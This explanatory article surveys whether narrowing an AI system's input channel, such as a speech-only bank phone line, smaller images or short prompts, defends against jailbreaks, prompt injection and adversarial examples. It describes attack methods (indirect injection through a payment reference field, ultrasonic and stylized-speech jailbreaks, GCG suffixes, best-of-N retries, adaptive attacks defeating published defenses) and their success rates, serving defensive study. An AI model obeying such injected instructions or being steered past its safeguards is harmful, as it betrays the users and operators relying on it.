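# Restricting Input Channels as a Defense Against Attacks on AI Systems

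## What does it mean to restrict an input channel?

Restricting an input channel means limiting what an AI system will accept as input, in the hope that an attacker with fewer possible inputs can do less harm. An input channel is the whole route from a user or the surroundings to the model, including the keyboard, microphone, camera or other sensor and any processing before the model reads the signal. Designers often narrow that route for convenience or cost, as with a speaker that takes only spoken input or a ticket machine with six buttons, but this may or may not also protect the system.

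A bank might put an AI assistant on its telephone line. A customer speaks, a language model (a system trained on text to read requests and write replies) interprets the request, and the assistant reads out a balance or transfers money. Callers, including attackers, cannot type, attach a file or show a picture.

Restricting an input channel mostly means taking away the sender's exact control over characters. A language model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and someone at a keyboard decides nearly every token the model sees. Several known attacks depend on that control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists techniques that disguise a request with ciphers, swapped symbols or computer encodings. Few of these disguises would remain intact if the request were spoken over the telephone.

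The attacker keeps the language itself. A caller can lie, invent an emergency, play a part, and ring back tomorrow with a better story. Speech even adds something that typing lacks. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) describes a prompt that failed as text and then worked on the same model when the experimenters had it spoken in a therapeutic or theatrical manner. Across several benchmarks, stylized delivery raised the attack success rate by up to 26% over text and over speech with mere acoustic distortion. (An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its aim. Studies count it differently, so the figure means little without the definition behind it.)

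### Who attacks, and with what

An adversarial input is any input that someone chooses to make an AI system behave in a way its operator does not want. The lying caller's story is one, even if it sounds ordinary. An adversarial example is an adversarial input made by altering an ordinary one, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice can alter the label a model assigns. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term more broadly for any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, altered or not. They criticize researchers for focusing on small alterations without showing that real attackers are limited to them.

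Their complaint applies to automated phone lines. Small, hidden alterations matter when a bystander might notice the attack. In one of their scenarios, an attacker hides a command to a home voice assistant inside a television advertisement and has to avoid alerting the people in the room. On a call to an automated line, only the machine is listening, so the caller can make the sound as strange as they like.

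A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model should only read as data, and who may never contact the system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, describing jailbreaks as a user working against the model's designer and prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. Some authors, including Vassilev and colleagues, also use the term "direct" prompt injection when the user supplies the overriding instruction, and call the hidden third-party kind "indirect".

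This difference determines whether a speech-only line helps the bank. Suppose an outsider sends a customer one cent and writes an instruction to the assistant in the payment's reference field. When the customer later phones to ask about recent transactions, the assistant reads the field. The instruction has reached it as text, through a channel that nobody had restricted. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions together. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast agents, which are language models that call tools and act on the results, with ordinary software, which has isolated interfaces for different inputs. An agent keeps everything in a single memory with only written separators between the parts. Of the 37 attack papers they collected, 20 concerned the indirect route.

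Sound can also carry an injection, as *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. Each source of input is therefore a channel to guard, and restricting the user's channel does not restrict the others.

Restricting an input channel shrinks what *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the attacker's action space, meaning the kinds of input that the attacker can present to the model. The action space is separate from what the attacker knows. White-box attackers can inspect the model's internals, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. A telephone caller is normally a black-box attacker, but the telephone doesn't stop the caller from practicing on other models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks developed on openly downloadable models can carry over to closed ones.

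### Four places to put the limit

"Restriction" can refer to a limit at any of four points along the channel, and the points differ in whom they constrain.

| Where the limit lies | In the telephone assistant | Does it hold when a machine makes the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can produce | Sounds that a human voice can make | No |
| What the sensor can register | Sounds that the microphone and line can carry | Yes |
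| What processing leaves | The words of a transcript | Yes, for whatever the processing removes |
| What the model may act on | Balance inquiries, but no transfers | Yes |

People who propose a speech-only or handwriting-only system usually have in mind human-producible inputs, meaning those a person can make with voice, hands or body, using at most simple objects and no electronic playback. But the system receives its input through a sensor, which may register a great deal that no person could make. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes jailbreaks of speech-driven language models that use near-ultrasonic sound, which microphones pick up but listeners cannot hear.

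An attacker who puts a machine in front of the sensor is no longer limited to what a person can produce. A loudspeaker can deliver an attack over the air, as sound that travels through a room to a microphone. On a telephone line, software can feed a digital file directly into the call. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of voice identification that banks use on the phone. They point out that a caller in an audio-only exchange completely controls the recording environment. The machine methods they list include replayed recordings, synthesized speech and software that converts one person's voice into another's.

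Making a machine call on a speech-only line no longer takes specialized attack tools either, because an ordinary consumer service can now do the caller's talking. The iNews24 article *Something That Isn't a Person Phoned the Company* (Kim Da-un, 2026) reported in December on a South Korean recruiter who got a call from an applicant's AI assistant. In a fairly human voice, the assistant asked whether the interview could be moved to another time. Other people replied to the recruiter's post with similar stories, though these anecdotes don't show how common such calls are.

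Designers can try to restore the lost limit with liveness detection, which checks that a signal comes from a living person at the sensor and not from a recording or a synthesizer. If the check works, the system accepts only signals that a person can produce. Ahmed and colleagues observe that such defenses assume the attacking signal never comes from a human, and they violated that assumption by having volunteers speak through a tube. Liveness checks also can't stop a live person from reading aloud words that a machine composed.

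Processing comes after the sensor, so it constrains people and machines alike. One design for the bank's assistant transcribes the call and gives the language model only the words, which removes the soothing or theatrical voice before the model can respond to it. Another design uses an audio-language model, which takes sound directly as input and so receives the manner of speaking along with the words. (A vision-language model likewise takes images as well as text.) The caller's experience may be identical with either design, but transcription prevents an attacker from influencing the model through manner of speaking, though not through a persuasive story.

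Limits on what the model may act on are the least visible to the caller. A system might pass only an account number and a date from the call into fixed fields and ignore the rest, or it might give the model no means of moving money. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that jailbreaks of voice assistants with access to tools can trigger unauthorized system commands. A jailbroken assistant without those tools can do harm only through what it says. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which developers assume that the model will misbehave when given malicious input and design the rest of the system accordingly.

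### How much a channel can carry

Expressiveness is the number of different inputs a channel can carry. One can state it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of inputs, or as the number of quantities an attacker can vary independently. A five-item menu allows 5 inputs, or about 2.3 bits. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 50,000¹⁰ inputs, or about 10⁴⁷. That is about 156 bits, at 15.6 bits per token.

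A tester can try all five menu items in a few minutes, but trying every ten-token string would take about 3 × 10^30 years at a billion trials per second. Exhaustive testing is valuable because it replaces a guess about unseen attacks with a list of results. Even for a menu, though, one trial per item is enough only if the response depends on the menu choice alone. If the model generates its answers partly at random, each item needs more than one trial. If the system remembers earlier choices, the tester has to try sequences of choices. With five items, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten choices, which is still feasible to test, but about 95 trillion sequences of twenty.

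For speech, a rate is more useful than a total. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading versions of the same 15 texts, and measured how many syllables each speaker produced per second. They used separate written material to estimate the information in a syllable, given the syllable before it in the same word. At 5 bits per syllable, guessing the next syllable is like choosing among 32 possibilities, and at 8 bits, among 256 (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). Speakers of languages with less informative syllables tend to talk faster, and the product of the two measurements averaged 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. This figure covers only linguistic information and leaves out mood, loudness and the speaker's identity.

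Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a lower estimate of about 10 bits per second for human behavior in general. They count how many distinct actions a person can choose among in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. Their expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The same calculation gives 13 bits per second for narration at 160 words a minute. Their table also includes Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 bits per second for speech. The two speech figures probably differ because the 39-bit calculation adjusts only for what can be predicted from the preceding syllable in a word, while the 13-bit calculation also adjusts for what a reader could guess from a longer stretch of text.

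Digital audio at 16 bits per sample and 16,000 samples per second can carry 256,000 bits per second, about 6,500 times the rate at which speech conveys linguistic information. A human voice uses very little of this capacity for words, but a machine can set each of a second's 16,000 samples separately.

Most of the gap consists of what Zheng and Meister treat as noise. They ignore how hard the typist strikes a key because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing the same key slightly harder does not change the text. Ignoring force is sensible when studying human performance but unsafe when studying attacks. If a sensor registers the force of a keystroke and a model receives it as input, an attacker can use it, whether or not anyone meant it to carry a message. Stylized speech succeeded against audio-language models in this way, by changing only the supposed noise while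 keeping the words the same.

These rates also change the answer to the question about the bank's caller. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person types at 10 bits per second and narrates at 13, so switching from keyboard to voice doesn't slow a human attacker down. The telephone does prevent pasting, so the attacker can't use a machine to fill the channel unless it has a speech synthesizer.

A slow channel can still have an enormous number of possible messages. Ten seconds of speech at 39 bits per second carries 390 bits, enough to pick one message out of 2 to the power 390. Even at 10 bits per second, there are 2 to the power 100 possible messages, far too many to test exhaustively. Both counts understate the attacker's choice, because they come from averages over ordinary language and an attacker is free to say improbable things. Choosing one ten-token string, as in the earlier example,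 requires 156 bits, which speech could in principle deliver in four seconds. The slowness of speech limits how many messages a caller can send in an hour much more than it limits which message the caller picks, and the caller can use a computer to pick it beforehand.

### Defense or delay

A restriction is a defense if it stops an adaptive attacker, meaning one who designs the attack with knowledge of the restriction. If the attacker still succeeds but needs more effort, the restriction is a delay.

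Defenses need to be tested against adaptive attackers because many that did well in weaker tests have failed against them. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each one with methods tuned to it. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the 12 try to keep a model on the user's task while it reads untrusted material, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request afterwards. Against a fixed set of known attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to the defenses raised it above 95% for both. None of these defenses restricted the user to a narrower channel, so the result does not transfer directly to those that do. It does show that a low success rate for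 old attacks is weak evidence of security, including for a speech-only system tested only on attacks written for keyboards.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the underlying problem in terms of who moves first. A defender who sees the attack method before building the system can collect samples and train against them. With deployed systems, the attacker usually moves second and has plenty of time to study the restriction already in place.

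The value of a restriction also depends on how many times an attacker can try. A best-of-N attack tries many random variations of one request until one succeeds. If each variation has a 1% chance and the chances are independent, 100 tries succeed about 63% of the time and 500 tries more than 99% of the time. A restriction that cuts the success rate of a single attempt to 1% is therefore likely to delay the attack by a few hundred attempts at most. That delay may be useful on a telephone line, where each attempt takes a minute and the bank can block a number.

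A restriction that only delays attackers can still count as a defense if getting past it takes more resources than any attacker has. Encryption relies on this kind of security, since no one has shown that a good key is impossible to guess, only that guessing it takes more computation than anyone can muster. Nasr and colleagues accept such security, but they don't call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. The designer has to show that the delay is long enough. For a five-item menu, the designer can show something stronger by testing every case. That is impossible for ten seconds of speech, so the evidence has to come from attackers who knew about the restriction and tried hard to get past it.

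The same restriction can also completely block one attack and barely hinder another, depending on what the attacker wants. The bank's phone line stops a caller from using a doctored photograph, because the caller has no way to send one, but it may not even delay a caller with a good story.

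## Does a smaller input space make a model harder to attack?

In most experiments on images, a smaller input space makes a model harder to attack, because an attacker with fewer pixels has to change each one more. A small input space also limits how much exact text an attacker can make a language model write. It helps much less when the attacker only has to change a decision, such as whether the model refuses a request.

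### Many tiny changes add up

A digital color image is a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, and one of 400 by 400 has 480,000. An image classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each possible label. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker changes every number by a small amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where its weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, and the total increase is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

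The combined size depends on how developers set the weights. They usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, because larger weights would make signals grow from layer to layer and smaller ones would make them shrink. The sizes of d such weights add up to about √d, so an attacker can move the score by about ε√d, while random noise moves it by about ε for any d. Since √d is about 111 for the image 64 pixels wide and 693 for the one 400 pixels wide, the attacker's advantage over noise is about six times greater for the larger image, with the same limit on the change to each input.

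Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that this square-root growth holds before training starts for a broad class of multilayer networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Their analysis is "first-order" because it approximates the network near a given image by a weighted sum like the one above.

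Training could in principle remove the effect, but ordinary training didn't. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-pixel images, enlarged them to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. Copying adds no information, yet the networks' sensitivity still grew with √d, and they became easier to fool. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly label images that have been altered to fool it, slowed this growth. Strong adversarial training nearly stopped it, but by then accuracy on ordinary images had started to drop.

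Shrinking images does not necessarily make a model safer. The same researchers tested this on about 80,000 pictures that were originally 256 pixels wide. Networks given adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-sized pictures than on shrunken copies. Shrinking had removed detail that these networks could use.

### When are adversarial examples unavoidable?

The square-root result is about the networks that people build. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether any classifier at all could avoid adversarial examples. They treat an image of n numbers, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one per label. When the cube has very many dimensions and a region fills half of it or less, almost all of the region's volume lies close to its boundary with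 other regions, so a small change moves most of its points across.

The theorem takes a class whose region fills at most half the cube. Let U be the greatest density of that class's images anywhere in the cube. U is 1 if the images are spread evenly and larger if they crowd together. Draw an image from the class at random. The probability that the classifier either mislabels it already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε is at least

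1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The exponent given here comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is above 99%. A distance of 1 means changing each number by about 0.9% of its range in the 64-pixel image and 0.14% in the 400-pixel image, so the guarantee covers fainter changes as images grow. A companion theorem considers an attacker who can change only some of the numbers, but by any amount. With U = 1, such an attacker can succeed on 99% of 64-pixel images by changing 255 numbers of their choice, or 2% of the total. For 400-pixel images, changing 0.3% is enough. This theorem doesn't apply to an attacker confined to a fixed patch.

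The guarantee depends on U. Neighboring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike, so the pictures occupy a tiny part of the cube, which can make U very large. If U grows as fast as the exponential term shrinks, the guarantee disappears.

Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, which they enlarge by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling a picture's width doubles the size of the change to which every classifier is vulnerable. The picture's length as a vector also doubles, so the change stays the same size relative to the picture. The extra pixels did not affect how well the best possible classifier could resist attack, although ordinary training produced networks that were easier to fool at larger sizes.

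The variety of the images mattered more than their size. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 numbers each, about as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the networks for photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. This suggests that lowering a camera's resolution achieves little if the scenes in front of it stay as varied.

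The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every input, so it doesn't cover a system that can answer "I don't know". An attacker might still be able to make such a system useless by causing it to give that answer to legitimate inputs. Some later theory covers particular kinds of network rather than all classifiers. For example, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to networks that have random weights and a design common in image recognition.

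### What happens when real images shrink

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures, a less artificial test than enlarging small ones by copying pixels. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated pictures in 10 classes, one for each generator (ResynthDB). They used each picture at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. At each size, they trained four types of network under four regimes: no defense, JPEG compression of the input, AI denoising of the input, and adversarial training. This gave 64 networks per image set and 192 in all.

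They then ran a white-box attack on every network, looking for the smallest change that would make it mislabel each image it had got right. They measured the size of the change, or distortion, as mean squared error, which is the squared change averaged over all the numbers in the image. Their main figure for each network is the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of those images. A lower figure means the network is easier to fool.

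CLIP+MLP, one of the four types, feeds the output of a pretrained image encoder, CLIP, into a small classifier. Without a defense, its figure on the seed photographs fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400. The table lists these results in millionths, along with those of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the food photographs.

| Images and network | Defense | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
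|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP+MLP | None | 1.74 | 0.902 | 0.366 | 0.173 |
| | JPEG | 2.11 | 1.05 | 0.528 | 0.323 |
| | Denoising | 19.7 | 10.0 | 3.64 | 1.71 |
| | Adversarial training | 4.54 | 2.48 | 1.37 | 0.799 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | None | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| | JPEG | 18.6 | 7.83 | 2.61 | 1.21 |
| | Denoising | 19.2 | 8.26 | 3.91 | 2.63 |
| | Adversarial training | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |

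On the food photographs, the required distortion fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of network and defense. Even with the most robust network at each size, going from 64 to 400 pixels cut the required distortion about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures. Defenses usually raised the distortion an attacker needed without removing the trend, though JPEG compression at 400 pixels made ResNet-50 slightly easier to attack than no defense did.

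Size still wasn't always the most important factor. With adversarial training, ResNet-50 at 400 pixels withstood about four times the distortion that fooled the undefended version at 64. For CLIP+MLP on seeds, denoising at 400 pixels helped about as much as shrinking to 64, and adversarial training helped less. The networks for smaller images were also typically less accurate on ordinary pictures.

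The changes are extremely faint. A mean squared error of 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ means a typical change of 0.13% of the brightness range, or about a third of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. At 400 pixels, the typical change is about a tenth of a step. An attacker who can only submit ordinary image files can't make such fine changes everywhere, and someone holding a picture up to a camera has much less control.

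The square-root theory correctly predicts the direction of the change but not its size. If an attacker needs the same total perturbation at every picture size, the mean squared error should fall by the same factor as the number of input values grows, which is 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels per side. In undefended ResNet-50 networks, it fell 8-fold on food pictures and roughly 130-fold on AI-generated pictures. The CLIP+MLP model resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, so its tenfold fall can't come from a larger encoder input. It may come from the additional values that an attacker can set before the resizing, or from the finer detail in the larger pictures.

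Shafahi and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain the trend either, because real images violate its assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class and wrote it as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means tighter crowding. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. The density U is then at least e^(λn), and the theorem guarantees something only if π times the mean squared error is larger than about λ. The mean squared error in these experiments was typically 10⁻⁴ or less, so π times that is at most about 0.0003. The formula therefore gives a negative probability, which guarantees nothing. The volumes are rough, because the researchers had to add altered copies of their pictures to reach at least 30,000 per class, but the shortfall is more than a thousandfold.

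So larger images were easier to attack even where the best-known proof that attacks are inevitable does not apply. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. If it is network design, better networks could make it unnecessary to restrict input size as a defense.

They also measured how much more an attacker must distort an image to get a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. For the most robust networks on seeds, the required distortion was 3.8 times as high at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as high at 400. For food the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, while for AI-generated pictures it showed no steady trend. However, targeting one of 15 or 30 labels is a small demand compared with making a language model write a particular sentence, which is one of vastly more possible outputs.

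### How much text can an attacker dictate?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, treated this as a question of bits in and bits out. A language model first converts each input token into a list of numbers, called activations, which its later layers process. Fort let the attacker alter the activations of the first few tokens directly, and measured how long a string of random tokens the attacker could force the model to write, exactly and in order. The expected relationship takes four steps:

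1. Specifying one output token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits, so specifying t tokens takes t · log₂V bits.
2. If each token has d activations and the computer stores each as p bits, an attacker who controls the activations of a tokens controls a · d · p bits.
3. Suppose the attacker must control χ bits of input for every bit of output. Fort calls χ the attack resistance. The longest string the attacker can dictate, t_max, then satisfies a · d · p = χ · t_max · log₂V.
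4. Solving for t_max gives t_max = κ · a, where κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V). Fort calls κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate with one input token's activations.

The experiments tested step 3, which is a hypothesis. Fort took t_max to be the length at which half the attempts succeeded, and found that it grew linearly with a. Giving the attacker only some of the activations, or making one alteration work on several texts at once, shortened the string by about the predicted factor. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the attack multiplier ranged from 24 to 128. The attack resistance stayed between 15 and 25 within the Pythia family of models but reached 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1, so it is only roughly constant.

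No experiment is needed to show that if a model always gives the same reply to the same input, a channel that allows N inputs can produce at most N replies. A user of a five-item menu can get at most five replies, so they can't dictate arbitrary text. For the same reason, the attack resistance can't be below 1 for an attacker who wants to be able to force every possible string.

Fort attacked the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, both by altering its activations and by replacing its input tokens. The model has 512 activations per token at 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, or 15.6 bits per token. The activation attack had a multiplier of 24.2, so it needed to alter about 1/24 of one input token's activations to dictate one output token. The token attack, which could only replace whole input tokens, as someone at a keyboard can, needed about 8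 input tokens per output token.

| What the attacker controls | Input tokens per output token | Input bits per output token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.041 | 339 | 21.7 |
| Whole tokens | 8.3 | 130 | 8.3 |

Altering activations is about 200 times as powerful as altering input tokens when counted in tokens, but 2.6 times less efficient when counted in bits. Fort's introduction describes the two attacks as within a factor of 2 of each other, but the paper's results give 2.6. Averaging may explain the difference. Forcing one, two and four output tokens took 11.7, 16.7 and 33.4 input tokens, and Fort's average of about 8 input tokens per output token seems to give the most weight to the least precise measurement. The usual weighting, which favors the most precise one, gives about 11 and a gap of almost exactly 2. The model probably doesn't use all 16 bits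 of each activation, which would narrow the gap further.

The 200-fold difference mostly disappears when measured in bits, which supports the idea that the size of the attacker's input space limits exact control. However, this result comes from one small model and one simple token search, and a better search could lower the figure for typed input.

Fort concludes that converting input to tokens is a strong defense because it removes most of the numbers an attacker could otherwise set. Some vision-language models give up part of that protection by inserting images as activations among the text. An attacker who supplies the image has less control over those activations than Fort did, since the image must first pass through an encoder, but can still vary far more than someone typing can. In a voice assistant, transcribing speech before it reaches the model restores the restriction to tokens.

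### What can a short prompt reach?

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied prompting using control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system through its inputs. An output is "reachable" if some permitted input produces it. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and, for each, searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a given token the model's top prediction for what came after the passage.

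When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models, the largest of which had 40 billion parameters. That figure overstates how easy control is, because the model often already assigns the correct token a high probability. For targets among the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, it succeeded only 46% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model. These figures are minimums, since a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

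The 46% is close to Fort's result, in which forcing a single random token succeeded half the time with 11.7 input tokens. The models differ a hundredfold in size and the searches were different, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. Still, both results suggest that forcing one arbitrary token takes around ten well-chosen input tokens.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens influence one another inside these models. An attacker who adds k tokens can offset the effect of the text they can't change only up to an amount proportional to k. If that text moves the output further from the target than this, no choice of k tokens will produce the target. A cap on prompt length can therefore make some outputs unreachable, although the theorem covers only a single attention layer, not a whole model.

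Fort and Bhargava measured models that were small or are now old, and most had not been trained to refuse requests. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, tested newer models, but with ordinary requests instead of optimized strings. They asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at a chosen level of formality, from 0 to 1, and gave feedback over up to five turns. A model counted as fully controllable if users could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of opening conversations. None of the models met this standard with a plain request. When the request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B met it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

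Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, control improved with size, but even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. These results show that a person making plain requests has much coarser control than a program searching for the best tokens. A channel that carries only ordinary language would therefore deprive an attacker of some precision. The results don't show that newer models are harder to attack.

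The same work gives a formula for how many random trials a tester needs. With two outcomes, safe and unsafe, about 370 trials give 95% confidence of having seen any outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. But Cheng and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only for the kind of inputs the tester sampled. Attackers choose their inputs instead of sampling them at random, so an unsafe reply that appears once in a million random requests may appear every time for an attacker who knows which request triggers it.

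### Tipping a decision takes fewer bits

Making a model output a randomly chosen token is hard because very few inputs produce it. Many more inputs may get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, since the attacker will accept any wording of the answer. If a share q of the inputs a channel allows would work, an attacker trying allowed inputs at random needs about 1/q tries, so the channel has to offer only about log₂(1/q) bits. If one input in a hundred works, that is 6.6 bits, less than half of what a single token from Pythia's vocabulary carries. Fort's ratio for whole tokens suggests a similar amount, about 8 bits of input for one yes-or-no outcome, though Fort measured it on random text, not refusals.

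Measured attacks on models trained to refuse are also short. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the adversarial text in successful attacks averaged fewer than three tokens across all the models tested. At 15.6 bits each, three tokens carry 47 bits, about as much information as just over a second of speech. Even a five-item menu, which carries 2.3 bits, is enough if one of its items triggers the behavior the attacker wants, so judging a channel's safety requires knowing what the permitted inputs do as well as how many there are.

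## What can an attacker do with typed text alone?

An attacker who can only type text can still get leading AI models to break their rules, often with plain prose that anyone could write. Researchers used to consider text a fairly safe input. WNCG's *AI can now defend itself against malicious messages hidden in speech* (2019), a news item from a University of Texas research group, explains that this was because an attacker can make tiny changes to a picture or a sound wave but can't alter a word by 1%.

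The belief had some basis. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of an image at once, but can't change a word partway into another. An attack on text has to try whole replacements, and the number of combinations quickly becomes enormous.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, found that an attacker doesn't need to try every combination of word swaps. Their program finds the word that a text classifier relies on most, replaces it with the synonym that does the most damage, and moves on to the next word. For some common classifiers, under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a swap helps the attacker less the later it is made. Taking the best swap each time therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible set of swaps would. The attack, which included swaps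 as small as a contraction, cut classifiers' accuracy to 17% on news, 31% on e-mail and 30% on Yelp reviews.

Chatbots trained to refuse requests resisted automated attacks for longer. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing text attacks had little success against them. Either the models were robust or the attacks were too weak to show that they weren't. A much stronger attack appeared the next month.

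### Gibberish and ordinary prose

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to add after a request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the one under attack. GCG calculates which token swaps should make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string looks like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

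Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran the search on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The resulting strings jailbroke them on 79% and 96% of requests, respectively. The strings also worked on 70% of requests to Falcon, which was not used in the search, but on only 4% and 12% for two other models. The search took about half a million model evaluations, and Jain and colleagues estimated that it needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an image attack. Text was therefore harder to attack, but not hard enough to protect the models. Anyone can also type a finished string without repeating the search.

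Attacks in ordinary prose don't need a search. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a catalog of jailbreaks that ordinary users wrote without access to a model's internals, using techniques such as role-play and false claims of special authority. Of the 37 prompt injection papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 23 used text that people wrote by hand or that followed simple rules, and 14 used automated optimization.

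Where researchers have compared the two styles on AI agents, prose has worked better. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested both on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. A method in which one language model writes and revises readable instructions for another succeeded 45.2% of the time, and it does not need access to the target's internals.

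The readable method succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, a much stronger model, and attacks developed on the small open models did not transfer to it. Hofer and colleagues partly blame GCG's poor performance on unstable searches at practical computing budgets, so a better search might narrow the gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that newer models also resist gibberish strings better.

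### Can a filter reject suspicious text?

Gibberish has an obvious weakness, which is that it doesn't look like anything a person would write. A perplexity filter exploits this by rejecting text that a language model finds improbable. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and for a text of t tokens the perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/t) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)]

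If the model assigned each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent prose.

The filter caught essentially all of the first gibberish attacks, the GCG strings, on all five models. Jain and colleagues had set its cutoff just high enough to admit every request in a standard set of harmful requests without added strings. A windowed version, which looks for a burst of improbable text anywhere in the prompt, caught every GCG string. However, the simple filter also rejected 6% of ordinary prompts and the windowed one 9%, which would be too many for most services.

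Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, attribute such false alarms to code, mathematics, misspellings, languages other than English and very short phrases, which can all have high perplexity, in some cases ten times that of an attack. GCG prompts are long as well as improbable, so they trained a detector on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

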